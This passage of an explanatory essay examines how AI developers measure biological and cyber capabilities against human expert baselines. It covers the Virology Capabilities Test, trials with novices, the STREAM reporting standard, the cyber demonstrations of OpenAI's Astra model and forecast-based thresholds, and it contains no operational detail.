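*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues in response that safety assessments give tacit knowledge too much weight. It discusses a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and earlier efforts to write down the steps of difficult biological work. A case like the Norwegian's shows that determined people can sometimes acquire practical skill alone, but not how often they fail, because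 failed attempts are much less likely to become known.

Materials are another limit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, argues that building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment as well as classified information. OpenAI therefore focuses on biological and chemical threats, and considers biological ones potentially more severe.

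A shortage of materials does not by itself weaken the scarcity argument. If it stops 90 percent of both specialists and novices, the number of attacks falls by 90 percent with or without the tool, so the tool still multiplies that number by eleven. The multiplier shrinks only if novices find the materials harder to obtain than specialists do, which seems likely, since a specialist may already work in a suitable laboratory.

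Hardly anyone wants to kill large numbers of people, which keeps the absolute risk low. If one capable person in 100,000 would make an attempt, the expected number of attempts in the invented example rises from 0.1 to 1.1. But differences in intent could also make k larger than one. Specialists spend years in institutions where colleagues know them, and someone who wants to hurt people may not have the patience for a doctorate. If that intent were five times as common among the newly enabled people as among specialists, and nothing else differed, the expected number of attempts would rise 51-fold.

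Evaluations can provide evidence about skill, and sometimes about access to materials, but none of them measures intent. Intent is the most uncertain number in the calculation, and even a perfect test of a model's abilities would leave it unknown.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

A test of tacit skill needs questions whose answers aren't in textbooks. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues had virologists write 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no false ones.

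Other virologists with doctoral-level training provided the baseline. Each answered questions matched to their own specialities and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1 percent, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

This baseline is stronger than most. The virologists answered questions on their own areas of work, whereas GPQA's specialists answered questions from anywhere in their field. The 94 percent figure also comes from comparing the model with each virologist separately, so a few weak participants can't be the only reason the average was low.

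Even so, the 22 percent score understates the experts' ability. Suppose a question has five statements and someone judges each correctly 74 percent of the time, independently of the others. That person gets all five right 0.74^5, or 22 percent, of the time. Someone who judges each correctly 85 percent of the time gets all five right 44 percent of the time. On questions like these, the model would double the experts' score by being about 11 percentage points more accurate on each statement. Some of the experts' apparent mistakes may also be errors in the answer key, as with GPQA.

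The test measures whether a model can give someone advice on what went wrong that used to require access to an experienced colleague. It doesn't measure whether a beginner could describe the problem well enough to get that advice, or follow it correctly. Measuring those abilities takes experiments with beginners.

### Trials with novices

The first trials of this kind asked people to write plans. *AI and biological risk* reports that when Meta tested Llama 3, now a very old model, people with little or moderate skill who had access to it did not plan significantly better attacks than people without it.

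Two studies in early 2026 produced quite different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the tests had baselines from experts who used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI outperformed the experts on three of them.

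The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have. Comparing novices with experts may therefore understate what a more skilful user could achieve. The study also suggests that the novices sometimes contributed little, much as in Mercor's study, where the models no longer needed the accountants' help.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment into a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five tasks that together represented a longer biological procedure. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core of the procedure, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

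These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With groups of this size, the trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate to about 22 percent, more than three times the rate without it. The result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the rate.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same improvement applied independently to each of five steps in a row, completing all five would be 1.4^5, or about 5.4, times as likely. The completion rates show no sign of an increase that large, but too few people finished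 to rule out a smaller compound effect.

Together, the two studies support the objection about tacit skill, at least for the models of 2025. AI helped novices much more with problems on a screen than with work at a lab bench. Several generations of models have appeared since the trial, which took place in the summer of 2025.

### Comparisons by years of experience

The UK government's AI Security Institute also uses training and experience as its scale. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) grades cyber security tasks by the kind of person who could do them. Models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by late 2025. In 2025 the Institute also tested the first model that could complete some expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

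In biology and chemistry, the Institute compared models' answers with those of people with doctorates in the relevant subjects. It found that the models had overtaken these experts at answering technical questions and helping with laboratory problems, which agrees with the *Virology Capabilities Test*.

Years of experience are easy for a minister or a company director to understand, but they are a rough measure of difficulty. People with ten years' experience vary enormously in ability, and a task's grade is a judgement about who could normally do it. A model that completes a few expert-level tasks may also be less useful to an attacker than an expert, who can usually do most tasks at that level and several below it.

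### What STREAM asks of a baseline

A reader can weigh results like these only if the developer explains how it obtained them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM standard for this purpose, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

Besides describing its baseliners, a developer has to report statistics on their performance and explain how it got them to perform at their best. It also has to describe any differences between the human and model versions of the test. That requirement would apply to the *Virology Capabilities Test*, where the experts answered only questions in their own areas.

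A developer that justifies leaving out a human baseline must still provide another comparison and explain what it shows. An older model would be acceptable, despite the risk of ratcheting.

STREAM's most useful criterion may be whether a report states which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer committed to this before the test. Without such a commitment, a company whose model beats the experts can decide afterwards that the test was too easy.

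The standard assesses only how well a developer reports a test, so a company could get full marks for an honest account of a poor baseline. It also doesn't directly cover red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. *AI and biological risk* notes that Anthropic relied on a single expert when red-teaming Claude Opus 4 for its highest level of biological risk. That expert may well have been right, but we can't know whether a second one would have agreed.

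Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as the AI Security Institute, and publish a statement from that body, so that the public doesn't have to rely only on the developer's word.

### When models outscore the experts

Tests based on expert performance are most useful when models do badly on them. If a model can't answer questions that any competent virologist could answer, it probably can't replace one. But a model that answers them all may still be unable to help anyone build a weapon, because that takes more than answering questions. OpenAI acknowledges this and treats some of its tests as able to rule out a dangerous ability but not to prove one exists.

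Beating the experts' score becomes weaker evidence that a model is dangerous as more harmless models beat it too. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks before the test that a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and 95 percent of dangerous models would beat the experts' score. If only 10 percent of harmless models would also beat it, doing so raises the probability of danger to 70 percent. Once 90 percent of harmless models can beat the same score, doing so raises the probability only to 21 percent.

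Companies have often responded by assuming that a model is over the threshold. OpenAI has done this when it couldn't rule the possibility out, even without direct evidence. According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 and applied safeguards. This is a reasonable policy for a single threshold, because unnecessary safeguards usually do less harm than missing ones. However, the threshold can then no longer distinguish between models, since every later model will be over it too.

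A company then has to look for a higher threshold. OpenAI's framework for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model, has one level for models broadly equivalent to an expert and another for models superior to "the most expert humans". Anthropic's CB-2 likewise refers to world-leading specialists. A baseline at this level is hard to measure because there may be only a handful of such people for a given problem, and their scores would be of little use in judging how far a model surpassed them.

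Evaluators then rely more on judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision to place Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, says the decision depended heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for this threshold since May 2026. Experts who examine a model's plan can notice weaknesses that a fixed test would miss, but they are slow and scarce, and may not recognise a good idea that is unfamiliar to them.

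### Demonstrations instead of comparisons

In cyber security, evaluators can ask a model to attack a real system under controlled conditions instead of comparing it with experts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had, making it the first model OpenAI placed at that level.

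Astra scored 100 percent on an existing benchmark, but it might have seen the benchmark's material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 security flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model. Experts then directed Astra to look for flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and showed that an attacker could use them.

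The experts' part of this evidence is far stronger than the perfect score, because an attack that works proves that the model can carry it out, however a human specialist would have scored. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes such demonstrations on only two kinds of target. It still had to judge that the ability would extend to others, and that caution seems right for a safety decision.

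Biology has no equivalent of the direct tests possible in cyber security, because nobody can responsibly ask a model to complete a weapon to find out whether it can. Evaluators have to use harmless substitutes and estimate the rest. They will therefore probably keep comparing models with experts for longer in biology than in cyber security, even on tasks where models already outperform the experts.

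### Thresholds without a person

For automated AI research, developers have largely moved from comparing models with a skilled person to measuring how fast the whole field is progressing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reading of the company's own document, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by August 2026. A measure of the overall pace of progress can't saturate in this way, but it reveals danger late, because a company has to observe faster progress for some time before it can be sure.

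OpenAI's framework calls a superhuman research agent a "leading indicator" of the Critical level, and a sustained fivefold speed-up a "lagging indicator". The leading indicator gives more warning, but someone has to decide what counts as superhuman research, and METR and TasteVal have shown how much the answer depends on the task and the budget.

Anthropic tried to avoid the delay by using a forecast. On 10 November 2026 it told investors that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published an assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single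 model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on a forecast gives people time to prepare, but it makes the decision almost impossible for outsiders to check, because no test result could contradict it at the time. Despite its faults, an expert baseline lets others repeat the comparison.

Some developers are also changing what they have to prove. While models were weak, a company could argue that its model was safe because it couldn't do anything very dangerous. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The next month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any major training run that rewards a model for success. Ideally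 this would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already require safety cases. A company can make such an argument even for a model that surpasses every expert, if it has good evidence that the safeguards work.

OpenAI still relies partly on human ability as a reference point. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its call for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improves and as people become more capable. To judge when a model reaches a limit, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity can keep improving after a model has outperformed every expert on a benchmark, but there is no obvious way to convert it into a level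 of human ability. OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold.
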